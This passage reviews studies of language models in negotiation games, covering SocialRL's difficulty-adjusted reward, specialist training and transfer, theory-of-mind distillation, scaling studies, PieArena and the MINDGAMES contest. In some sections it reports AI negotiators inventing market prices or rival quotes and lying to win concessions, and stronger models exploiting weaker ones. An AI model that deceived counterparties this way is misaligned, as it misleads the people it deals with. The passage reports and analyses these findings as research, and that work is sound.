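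In one of the 1,030 conversations that Chawla and colleagues collected, the first player wanted water most, then food, then firewood. The second wanted food most, then firewood, then water. They agreed to give the first player all the water and one food, worth 19 points, and the second player the rest, worth 22. Their total of 41 was one point short of the maximum.

Players can gain less from trading in CaSiNo than in Deal or No Deal. An even split is worth 18 points to each player, or 36 in total, and the highest possible total is 36, 39 or 42, depending on how far the players' priorities differ. Trading therefore adds at most 17%, compared with an average of 50% in Deal or No Deal, according to figures from Liao and colleagues. The other player's preferences are also easier to work out in CaSiNo, because only six orders of priority are possible.

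The Calendar and Marketplace games come from Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of whether AI agents act in their users' interests. In Calendar, the other side's preferences are the reverse of the user's. A model that realised this could work them out from its own table, so the game hardly tests whether a model can infer preferences.

### A reward adjusted for difficulty

A score of 5 out of 10 may be good in one pool and poor in another. If both players assign the same values to the objects, neither can get more than 5 without leaving the other with less than 5. In the pool of one book, two hats and three balls, A can get 8 and still leave B with 6. Hua and colleagues therefore compare each score with a reference point that depends on the player and the pool.

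For the division games, they list every possible allocation and keep the ones that are Pareto-optimal. They then drop any in which one player would rather have the other's goods. The reference point, m, is the player's highest score among the remaining deals, as a fraction of the maximum. (If no deal passes both tests, they use the Pareto-optimal one that causes the least envy.)

In the example, a player is content with its own share if it is worth at least 5 of its 10 points. The deals (6,10), (7,8) and (8,6) satisfy both players, but (9,4) and (10,0) do not, because B would rather have A's goods. A's reference point is therefore 0.8 and B's is 1.

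The reward, r, depends on the player's score as a fraction of the maximum, z:

r = (σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)) / (σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The other terms stretch the curve so that a score of 0 earns 0 and a perfect score earns 1. If A scores 7, then z is 0.7 and (z − m)/0.2 is −0.5, for which σ is 0.378. Subtracting σ(−4), which is 0.018, leaves 0.360. The denominator is 0.731 − 0.018 = 0.713, so A's reward is 0.50. These are the rewards for the even split and the Pareto-optimal deals:

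| Points for A and B | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 (even split) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 6 and 10 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 8 and 6 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 9 and 4 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 10 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The curve is steepest at the reference point, so an extra point raises A's reward most when A's score is around 8. If both players valued the items in the pool identically, the reference point would be 0.5 and a score of 5 would earn 0.50, more than twice what it earns A here. This reward discourages a model from settling for an even split when a better trade is available.

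The reward curve also encourages risk-taking. Suppose A can have 6 points for certain, or can ask for 8 with a 60% chance that B agrees and a 40% chance that B walks away. Asking for 8 is worth 4.8 points on average, so A should take the 6 to maximize its expected points. But the reward for taking the 6 is 0.35, while the average reward for asking for 8 is 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.41. Hua and colleagues point out that the curve preserves the ranking of outcomes within a scenario, but this holds only when the outcomes are guaranteed. A model that learns from this reward will hold out for better deals more than its user might want.

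Job Interview uses the same curve with a different reference point, the contract that gives the worse-off side as much as possible. The other three games don't need a curve. In the price games, the buyer's reward is its share of the range between the two end prices. If the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100, a price of $70 earns the buyer 30/40, or 0.75. In Calendar, the worst slot that is free for both sides earns 0 and the best earns 1.

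### Scores before and after training

Hua and colleagues trained a separate model for each game using proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a higher reward than expected. A second model, with 1.7 billion parameters, learns to predict the final reward, and its prediction serves as the expected reward. Unlike SPIRAL, which rewarded only winning, their method rewards the quality of the deal.

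Training on the reward alone worked in four games but not in Craigslist. The untrained model almost never opened with a low offer, so the training had no successful examples to reinforce. For both price games, the researchers first trained the model to imitate example negotiations.

| Game | Untrained | Specialist | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
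| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

(The text of the paper gives the specialists' average as 0.615, but the six scores average 0.619.)

The specialists' average is slightly above GPT-5.2's and well below GPT-5.5's. It combines six models, each playing the one game it was trained on, while each GPT model played all six games without special training.

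Marketplace alone accounts for 48% of the total gain, and the two price games together for 67%. In Deal or No Deal, the untrained small model was already within 0.082 of GPT-5.5, so there was little left to gain. The description of the reward suggests that the published scores follow the reward curve. If they do, the rise of 0.073 in Deal or No Deal would equal only about 0.4 points out of 10 near A's reference point, and the rise in CaSiNo would be about two-thirds of a point out of 36 for the first player in the camping example.

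Because of the curve, these results can't be compared directly with the 6.0 points that Lewis and colleagues' crowd workers averaged. Hua and colleagues also give no score for a player that always proposes an even split.

### Ten scenarios and three opponents

The final evaluation used 10 scenarios per game, each played five times against each of three opponents, for 150 plays per game. Repeated evaluations gave small standard deviations, such as 0.008 for the Deal or No Deal specialist. But these measure how much the score changes when the model plays the same scenarios again, not how much it would change with different ones.

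Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) handle this better in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, a similar study of trained sellers. They had each seller play 1,152 games, but treated these as 64 independent groups when calculating margins of error because many games shared the same random draw. By that standard, SocialRL has about ten independent observations for each type of game. If the benefit of training varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over ten scenarios would have a standard error of 0.03. The gain in Deal or No Deal would then probably be real, but the gain of 0.027 in CaSiNo could easily be chance.

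The researchers tested the untrained model and GPT-5.2 again for a separate experiment on theory of mind, which provides a rough check of how much scores vary between tests. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.577 to 0.511 in Craigslist and rose from 0.579 to 0.626 in Job Interview. The untrained model's score in CaSiNo fell from 0.476 to 0.454, a difference nearly as large as the gain from training. In Deal or No Deal, neither model's score changed by more than 0.008.

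The choice of opponents may matter even more, and Hua and colleagues don't name the three they used or say whether the specialists had trained against them. In Microsoft's original version of Marketplace, every model bought from a seller played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all four models tested, including GPT-4.1, got almost none of the available gain. In SocialRL's version, GPT-4.1 scored 0.804. Both versions measure the buyer's share of the range between the two limits, so the difference must come from the sellers, the prompts or other changes to the game. The specialist's score of 0.838 may therefore depend as much on the sellers as on the buyer.

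Something similar may be true of Deal or No Deal. Holding out carries little risk against opponents that nearly always settle, and only 0.5% of the specialist's games ended without an agreement, compared with 43% when Lewis and colleagues' most stubborn agent played people.

### What the specialists learned to do

The effects of training are clearest in the Craigslist specialist. In the table, 0 is the buyer's target price and 1 is the advertised price, so negative offers are below the target.

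| Training | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth | First offers below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.04 | +0.35 | +0.41 | +0.45 | 3% |
| Imitation | −1.21 | −0.30 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 71% |
| Imitation, then reward | −1.48 | −0.73 | −0.22 | +0.01 | 78% |

For an item advertised at 275 dollars with a target of 209, the average opening offer fell from about 212 dollars to 111 after training. In one game with these prices, the untrained model opened at 209 and paid the full 275. The trained model offered 150, then 165, refused 250 and bought the item for 190.

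Imitation alone accounts for most of the rise from 3% to 78% that Hua and colleagues present as a sign of what training on the game achieves. It brought the figure to 71%, so the model mostly copied this tactic rather than discovering it through practice. Training with the reward led the model to raise its later offers more slowly.

The model also became much less likely to reveal its position. In Craigslist, 52.7% of its messages mentioned its target price before training, but only 1.0% did after imitation training. In Marketplace, 62% of its opening messages revealed its limit or budget. Training on the reward nearly eliminated this and lowered the average opening offer from 96% of the limit to 36%. With a limit of $100, the untrained buyer would open at about $96, leaving only about $4 of room to raise its offer.

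The model learned some dishonest tactics. After imitation, 29.6% of its Craigslist messages referred to market prices or similar items for sale, up from 3.7%. The game provides no such information, so the model made up some of these details.

In the other games, the specialists conceded less readily. The untrained model rejected offers in at most 3% of its moves, but after training it did so in about 14% of moves in Deal or No Deal and 20% in Job Interview. In one early game of Deal or No Deal, the untrained model accepted a single book when its partner resisted, although books were worth nothing to it and hats and balls were worth 5 points each. In CaSiNo, the untrained model once asked for all three packages of food and dropped to one after a single refusal, while the specialist would state that it needed at least two. The share of CaSiNo games in which the model conceded too much fell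 from 17.3% to 13.6%. Imitation without the reward had raised it to 29.4%.

The Calendar specialist also became more selective. It arranged a meeting in 74% of games and got the user's best slot in 38%. The Marketplace specialist, which the researchers used as a stand-in for a model without Calendar training, arranged a meeting in 92% of games but got the best slot in 16%.

Most of these changes don't require theory of mind, though they are useful in a program that bargains on someone's behalf. A program could do much the same by following a fixed rule: open low, never mention the limit, move slowly and refuse the first few bad offers. It would need only its own point table to protect its most valuable goods. To show that the specialists do more than this, researchers would have to compare them with such a program. Neither Hua and colleagues nor Tabacof and Joglekar did, though Tabacof and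 Joglekar list the missing comparison among their study's limitations.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the opening offer. Two of the larger sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained began naming most of their terms in their first message, one in 77% of games and the other in nearly 100%. But the seller that improved most did this in only 21%. Tabacof and Joglekar suggest giving every seller the same fixed opening and measuring how much of the improvement remains. The same test would work for SocialRL's buyers.

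### Transfer between games

If training had taught the model a general skill, such as working out what others want, each specialist should also do better in the games it had not practised. Hua and colleagues had every specialist play all six. The table shows the change from the untrained model's score, with each specialist's own game in brackets:

| Trained on | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Job Interview | Craigslist | Calendar | Marketplace | Average of other five |
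|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | (+0.073) | +0.015 | +0.002 | −0.036 | +0.069 | −0.024 | +0.005 |
| CaSiNo | +0.014 | (+0.027) | −0.016 | −0.009 | +0.030 | −0.006 | +0.003 |
| Job Interview | +0.027 | +0.035 | (+0.115) | +0.010 | +0.072 | −0.013 | +0.026 |
| Craigslist | −0.019 | +0.018 | −0.032 | (+0.265) | −0.035 | +0.317 | +0.050 |
| Calendar | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.168 | −0.151 | (+0.239) | −0.002 | −0.060 |
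| Marketplace | −0.025 | −0.012 | −0.108 | +0.184 | −0.033 | (+0.664) | +0.001 |

The average transfer from both division games is close to zero. Training on each raised the score in the other by about 0.015, which is within the usual variation between repeated evaluations. Neither helped in Job Interview, where a general skill at inferring preferences should have improved the score, because a player also has to find out which terms the other side cares about and trade accordingly.

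The large effects are between the two price games, Craigslist and Marketplace, where the same tactic works. The Craigslist specialist has the highest average in the last column only because of its result on Marketplace. On the other four games, it scored an average of 0.017 below the untrained model, and the Marketplace specialist scored 0.045 below.

The results of training on Job Interview are the best evidence that the model learned a broader skill. This training improved performance on both division games and raised the CaSiNo score to 0.511, slightly higher than training on CaSiNo itself did. Job Interview has many possible contracts, which may force a model to trade terms instead of relying on a few familiar splits.

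Yet training on Calendar, which has no goods to trade, improved the Deal or No Deal score by 0.024, almost as much as training on Job Interview did. Training on either Deal or No Deal or Job Interview also raised the Calendar score by about 0.07, and in both of those games the model learned to reject offers more often. The untrained model does badly in Calendar, and if it accepts proposed times too readily, as the Marketplace specialist did, learning to refuse more often would help. So the transfer may come from a general reluctance to accept the first offer rather than from a better understanding of the other side.

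That reluctance can also do harm. The Calendar specialist lost 0.168 in Job Interview and 0.151 in Craigslist. Calendar is zero-sum, so it may teach habits that don't suit a game where both sides can gain from a trade.

### One model for all six games

Hua and colleagues also combined the skills in a single model. They started with a model trained to imitate Craigslist negotiations, then trained it on one game at a time, using the transfer results to choose the order. Calendar came first because training on it hurt performance on other games, and Job Interview came last because later training tended to undo what the model had learned from it. The unified model averaged 0.627, slightly higher than the six specialists' average.

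The order made a clear difference. An order meant to be harmful scored 0.562, while a random one scored 0.584 according to the text and 0.578 according to the table. The scores for the six games support 0.584. But each order had only one training run, so chance may explain part of the gap.

The unified model's average is high because of Calendar, where it scored 0.742, far above the specialist's 0.540. It did worse than the specialists in the two games about dividing goods. It scored 0.617 in Deal or No Deal, where its gain from training was less than half the specialist's, and 0.482 in CaSiNo, hardly better than before training.

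Another method, which took less compute, trained one student model to imitate the specialists. The student played the games, and training moved its choice of words closer to what that game's specialist would have written. After 60 training steps, the student averaged 0.597, and its 0.664 in Deal or No Deal matched the specialist's score.

### Teaching theory of mind directly

The reward never tells a model whether it understood the other player. In a separate experiment on four of the games, Hua and colleagues tried to teach this understanding directly. They had the model write three things at each decision:

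- **Infer:** what the other player wants.
- **Act:** the model's own move.
- **Anticipate:** how the other player will respond to that move.

In the game with a book, hats and balls, A might write that B wants the book and has no use for hats (preference inference), offer B the book and two balls, and predict that B will accept (next-action prediction).

Asking the untrained model to use this format made it play worse. Its average score fell from 0.454 to 0.353, and its Job Interview score fell from 0.476 to 0.221. It inferred the other player's preferences correctly 61.8% of the time and predicted the next action correctly about 54% of the time. The researchers conclude that the prompt exposed a weakness in prediction. But the same model scored higher without the prompt, so a weakness it already had can't be the whole explanation. The extra writing may also have distracted it from earning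 its own points or caused formatting mistakes.

They then had GPT-5.2 play in this format and trained the small model to imitate it, including the inferences and predictions. This kind of training, in which one model learns from another's output, is called distillation. For comparison, they trained a second version to imitate moves alone. Neither version received any reward training. The table gives the results for models that learned one game at a time:

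| Game | Untrained | Prompt only | Imitating moves | Imitating all three parts | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 | 0.655 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 | 0.475 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 | 0.511 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 | 0.626 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 | 0.567 |

In every game, imitating all three parts worked better than imitating moves. It also worked better when one model learned all four games together, averaging 0.525 compared with 0.495. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose what each model learned from.

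Over half of the advantage comes from Craigslist, though, where the buyer knows from the start that the seller wants a higher price and only has to infer how low the seller will go. In the two division games, where private values matter more, the advantages were 0.016 and 0.020. With few scenarios, differences that small could be chance, although the advantage appears in all four games.

The comparison also doesn't show that the content of the extra text matters. A model that writes more before it moves may do better because it has more room to reason. A useful control would be to train a model to imitate traces of the same length that discuss only the player's own points. If that model did equally well, the improvement would not come from thinking about the other player.

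### Does better prediction lead to better deals?

After training on all three parts, the models predicted the next action about 30 percentage points more accurately, but their accuracy at inferring preferences rose only to between 63% and 71%. The trained models that were better at predicting the next action also scored higher, while accuracy at inferring preferences had little relation to the score. Hua and colleagues conclude that a negotiator has to foresee how the other side will react, not just know what it wants.

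This is plausible, and it fits the car sale, where models that had the other side's preferences in their prompts still made poor offers. But the correlation doesn't show that better predictions caused the better deals. If a model writes the three parts in the order given, it chooses its move before it writes the prediction, so the prediction can't improve that move. The prediction might influence later moves, or learning to predict might improve the model's choices less directly.

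A model's own offers can also make the replies easier to predict. A buyer that opens at a third of its limit can safely predict that the seller will refuse, but if it offers a price close to the seller's limit, the seller might accept or refuse. A model that learned to open low would get better at both predicting replies and haggling, even if neither skill helped the other. Longer or better training could also improve both skills independently.

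The weak result for preference inference is not conclusive either. The trained models differed by only about 8 percentage points on this measure, which leaves little variation to compare with their scores. Also, an inference counted as correct only if it matched the other player's preferences exactly, but a player can make a good offer without knowing the other's exact values, as the book, hat and ball example showed.

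To test for cause, researchers could train one model on traces without the predictions and another on traces without the inferences. They could also ask the model for its prediction before its move, then replace that prediction with a false one. If the move didn't change, the model wasn't using the prediction.

The specialists that learned from the reward did better than any of these models in three of the four games. Although they were never taught to infer or predict anything, they averaged 0.584, compared with 0.546 for imitating all three parts. Hua and colleagues don't report how accurately the specialists could infer or predict, so we don't know whether the best small negotiators in the study had become better at understanding the other side.

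## How negotiation results change with model capability

The SocialRL model got better at particular games through training on them. Models that are more capable overall might negotiate better even without such training, and the largest comparison of models so far suggests that they usually do. But the other side may end up worse off, and a model's rank can depend on which opponents it plays.

### Thirty models in three games

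In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. In item allocation, players divide a set of goods, as in the game with books, hats and balls. In treaty bargaining they agree on the terms of a diplomatic accord, and in participatory budgeting they decide which shared projects to pay for. The researchers varied how capable the models were, how many played (up to ten) and how much their interests conflicted.

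The researchers measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a 100-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time. They also varied how many tokens, or pieces of words, a model could use for reasoning.

They looked at two results. Joint efficiency is how much of the possible combined gain the players achieve. The other is how much a stronger agent takes beyond its fair share, which requires a definition of fairness. For the first two games, a thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* from April 2026 uses the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the highest product of the players' gains over their outside options. In the book, hat and ball game, that deal gives A 6 points and B 10:

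| Deal (A's points, B's points) | Product | Joint efficiency | A's points above its fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,6), the even split | 30 | 69% | −1 |
| (6,10) | 60 | 100% | 0 |
| (7,8) | 56 | 94% | +1 |
| (8,6) | 48 | 88% | +2 |
| (9,4) | 36 | 81% | +3 |

Suppose two weak models settle on the even split, and a stronger model replaces A. If they now agree on (8,6), joint efficiency rises from 69% to 88%, but A keeps the whole gain. If they agree on (9,4), efficiency still rises, but B loses 2 points.

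Zhang and colleagues found across their games that players wasted less as capability increased, but stronger agents also took more from weaker ones. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. Switching to a more capable model therefore doesn't guarantee that both sides gain.

The pattern varied by game. In participatory budgeting, the thesis version defines fairness by Lindahl cost sharing, in which each player pays in proportion to its benefit. If a project costs 60 and is worth 80 to A and 40 to B, A should pay 40 and B should pay 20. When money was short, failures to coordinate limited the results in this game more than exploitation did. Players who put their money into different projects can easily fund none of them.

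The treaty bargaining results are harder to interpret. Some of the clearest signs of exploitation in the thesis version came from this game, but Zhang and colleagues report that it was more stable under gaps in capability than the other two games.

More capable models also did not always do better when competition was high, according to another version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. One possible reason is that clever trades add little in such games, so a capable model has to gain mainly at the expense of the other side, which might refuse.

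Efficiency below 100% isn't always a sign of poor play. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that bargaining with private information cannot in general be both efficient and safe from players misstating their values. A player may turn down a good deal because it reasonably hopes for a better one.

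### A chat rating is not a size

This trend is based on LMArena ratings, which reflect which answers people like, so it doesn't show that results depend on parameter count or that small models negotiate worst. A recent small model can outrank a much larger one from a few years earlier, and in the multi-party game Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did about as well as Llama 3 with 70 billion. The rating also doesn't measure how well a small model could play a game after training on it.

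If the trend holds for lower-rated models, a stronger partner will probably find good trades with an untrained small model and keep most of the value those trades add. The small model's user would then do poorly even if the combined total looked efficient. This result wouldn't show which ability the small model lacked, because higher-rated models may also be better at arithmetic and at following the rules.

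A larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve bargaining results. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hakimov and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped GPT-5 mainly by preventing mistakes in its final claims. A moderate amount of reasoning may be enough to prevent most of those mistakes.

*LLM Rationalis?* reports that better models do not negotiate better, but it compares people with only four models, too few to establish or rule out a trend. Its more useful observation is that people adapted to their bargaining position, while the models fixed on an extreme of the range of possible agreements regardless of their leverage. A model could do this and still score well if its opponents usually gave in.

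### What a tough opponent exposes

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, used game theory to look for such weaknesses. They had nine language model variants bargain over how to divide items that each side valued privately. The models played one another and simpler programs, including one trained by reinforcement learning and one with a rigid strategy called Tough. The researchers then treated the choice of negotiator as a game in which each user picks a model or program and receives its average score against the other user's pick.

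This invented example has two models and a tough program. Each number is the average score of the negotiator on the left:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Tough | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Model Y | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Tough | 9 | 2 | 0 | 3.7 |

X has the best average. But if everyone uses X, a user can switch to Tough and score 9 instead of 7. This 2-point gain is the regret of using X in that population. If everyone uses Y, the regret is 0, because switching to X would score only 5 and switching to Tough only 2. A population of Y is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by switching alone.

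There is another mixture from which nobody wants to switch. If 60% of users choose X and 40% choose Tough, both choices score 5.4 on average, while Y would score 4. In this population Y has a regret of 1.4 points, so regret has to be interpreted with reference to a particular population.

Smithline and colleagues found in their real data that OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and best balanced the players' total score with fairness. They measured fairness partly by envy-freeness, meaning that neither side would rather have the other's goods. Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. They estimated the uncertainty of such results by bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data.

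Giving in to Tough can be the better choice within a single game. X scores 3 against Tough by giving in, while Y scores only 1. De Weerd's first-order agents likewise sensibly accepted a small gain from a partner that never conceded. But giving in makes it profitable to be tough, so a model may understand its opponent well and still be exploitable.

Smithline and colleagues also found that adding strategic guidance to the prompt step by step reduced blatant mistakes. Some of a model's apparent weakness may therefore come from its instructions.

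### Frontier models and business students

Comparing models with each other also can't show whether any of them bargains well by human standards. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exercises from an MBA negotiation course. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds over things like the price of a property or the terms of a job.

The study is named after "the pie", the players' combined gain over their outside options. If A's outside option were 5 points and B's were 0, the deal (7,8) would create a pie of 2 + 8 = 10 points, and A's share would be 20%. A player therefore gets no credit for points it would have had anyway.

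Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept those that could walk away when no deal would benefit both sides and could complete a valid deal on several issues. After removing near-duplicates and adding newer releases, they had 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the 13 is known to be small, so the study can't be used to rank small models, but its two entry tests would be a sensible first check for them.

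These are the main comparisons with students:

| Exercise | Players | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer (SnyderMed) | Two students | 23 | 87% of the largest possible pie |
| Job offer (SnyderMed) | Two copies of GPT-5 | 20 | 96% of the largest possible pie |
| Property price (Main Street) | Student sells, GPT-5 buys | 68 | GPT-5 takes 60.3% |
| Job offer (Hire Talent) | Student and GPT-5, in either role | 40 | GPT-5 takes 46.2% |

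GPT-5 took significantly more than the students did in the price negotiation, but the students always played the seller. No students played each other in this exercise, so some of GPT-5's lead may come from an advantage in the buyer's role.

The second job negotiation is a fairer comparison because the researchers assigned the roles at random and the students had just had lessons on trading across several issues. The students took 53.8% of the pie, which is not significantly different from half. With 40 sessions, the study could have missed a moderate difference, so this result doesn't prove that GPT-5 and the students were equally skilled. All the students came from one business school and played for course credit, feedback and a chance of a cash prize. GPT-5 also had extra help in this exercise from a program that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round.

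To rank the models, Zhu and colleagues had them play each other and estimated each model's skill from its share of the pie. Their formula corrects for role and for who speaks first. When the two sides are otherwise equal, it predicts that a model's share will be 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead in skill over its opponent. For example, a lead of 0.4 gives a predicted share of about 60%.

Ranking by share has the same drawback as counting wins. A would rank higher with (5,4), where it gets 56% of the pie, than with (7,8), where it gets 47%. Zhu and colleagues report the size of the pie separately, and both numbers are needed to judge a negotiator.

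The tracking and planning program helped weaker models most. When copies of the same model negotiated the first job offer, the program raised Claude Opus 4.5's result from 80% to 90% of the largest possible combined payoff, but GPT-5's only from 96% to 97%. It also made some models worse at arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic accuracy in multi-issue games fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, perhaps because the extra notes gave it more to keep track of.

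Arithmetic accuracy was one of the clearest differences between generations, at 5.4% for GPT-4.1 and 100% for GPT-5.2. Yet Grok 3, with 15.3% accuracy, captured 85% of the largest possible pie when it negotiated with a copy of itself, nearly as much as the student pairs. A model can apparently find good trades without calculating their exact value, which fits the earlier point that a little inference often helps a lot.

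Some models also got a little more by lying. Another language model judged which messages were lies, and a model that lied more than its opponent tended to take a larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation. Lying was often more common in price negotiations. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in multi-issue games and 46.8% in the price game. Invented costs or rival quotes are hard to check, and a model can use them to win concessions without understanding the other side well.

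### An arena with a division for small models

A 2025 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had a separate division for small models. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes the contest, which ran on TextArena and is unrelated to the persuasion game of the same name. The 76 teams submitted 944 agents. The Efficient division allowed only models with openly available weights and up to about 9 billion parameters, while the Unlimited division allowed any model.

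Of the four games, only Colonel Blotto, the battlefield game that Kempinski and colleagues also used, involves allocating resources. This version has three battlefields and several rounds. Players can't talk and have no goods to trade, so the game tests whether a player can anticipate an opponent's habits, but not whether it can negotiate. The other games are a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players talk before choosing whether to cooperate; Codenames, a word game; and Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles.

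A team called In2AI won the Efficient division for the first three games with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that it had trained by reinforcement learning. These are the ratings of the top three teams, which all started at 25:

| Team | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 36.8 | 39.3 | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| STARS | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
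| RLGaming | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.2 | 25.8 |

In2AI led in Blotto, but nearly two-thirds of its overall lead over STARS came from the Prisoner's Dilemma. None of the three teams made an illegal move in a combined 446 Blotto games, so format errors can't explain the Blotto ranking. That ranking is therefore better evidence of skill than many small-model results in negotiation.

In2AI also won the Unlimited division with the same model, averaging 38.0. The second- and third-place teams used GPT-5 without training it on the games and averaged 37.1 and 34.2. In2AI's lead over second place is small. For comparison, ratings in Secret Mafia had uncertainties of nearly 3 points. But the result supports SocialRL's finding in bargaining that a small model trained on particular games can keep up with a much larger model not trained on them.

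STARS came second in the Efficient division without any training. Its model, also Qwen3-8B, wrote short programs to work out legal and promising moves. Another team's player was a network of 6.8 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of Qwen3-8B. The network learned partly from moves that language models suggested, and it won 78.4% of 1,000 Blotto games in the team's own tests. Success at Blotto therefore doesn't require a language model, let alone one that reasons in words about what its opponent believes.

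Extra reasoning steps helped weaker models in PieArena, but they could harm untrained small models in two other studies. In Secret Mafia, RLGaming gave Qwen3-8B a memory and had it write down guesses about the other players. Its win rate fell from 25.0% to 16.7%, then rose to 45.0% after it was trained on games played by a stronger model. Hua and colleagues saw a similar decline when they asked their untrained 4-billion-parameter model to infer and anticipate. A small model may need practice at using such notes before they help.

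### Choosing the opponents

In2AI trained its model by playing it against other models instead of copies of itself. The first opponent was gpt-oss-120B, prompted to be aggressive, cooperative, analytical or unpredictable. In2AI later added stronger opponents, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept the earlier ones.

SPIRAL found self-play better than training against a fixed opponent, which doesn't necessarily conflict with In2AI's win. SPIRAL used one fixed opponent at a time and judged the result largely by performance on other tasks, whereas In2AI trained against many opponents and competed on the games it had practised. The mix of opponents may not explain In2AI's win, since the team also had a careful system for assigning rewards and penalising illegal moves.

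In Blotto, a model trained against too narrow a set of opponents can learn a strategy that fails against others. Suppose each player has 20 troops and an opponent always sends 8, 8 and 4 to the three battlefields. A model that learns to reply with 9, 9 and 2 will win every round, but the same reply loses to 10, 0 and 10. RLGaming reported that its trained models had overfitted in this way, learning to counter particular patterns of troops.

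The choice of partner matters just as much in testing. In the invented example with X, Y and Tough, X scores 7 points in self-play and Y scores 6. These scores measure how well each model cooperates with a copy of itself, but not what it would concede to a different partner.

A fixed opponent gives every model the same test. *MINDGAMES* has released a frozen set of top small entries so that researchers can compare future agents with those of 2025. New agents don't change the ratings of the frozen ones. But developers can train against a known set until their models beat it without getting better at the game in general.

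When models play a mix of opponents, the result depends on how common each opponent is. If X, Y and Tough are equally common, X leads Y by 5.0 to 4.3. If eight out of ten opponents are Y, one is X and one is Tough, Y leads by 5.5 to 5.0, though neither model has changed. A leaderboard can shift like this whenever several teams submit versions of the same model.

Equilibrium analysis avoids this problem, because extra copies of Y don't change what anyone could gain by switching. But it requires researchers to estimate a score for every pairing, including each strategy against itself. Three strategies make 6 pairings and 11 make 66, and each pairing needs enough games to rule out luck.

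Testing a model against a good mix of opponents can still miss a weakness if researchers record only the model's own score. X scores higher than Y in self-play, against Tough and against an equal mix. Its weakness shows only in the 9 points that Tough earns against it. A useful experiment would train three copies of the same small model to divide goods, one by self-play, one against a single opponent and one against a varied group. Each copy would then play unfamiliar opponents, including a stubborn one, and the researchers would report both sides' points.
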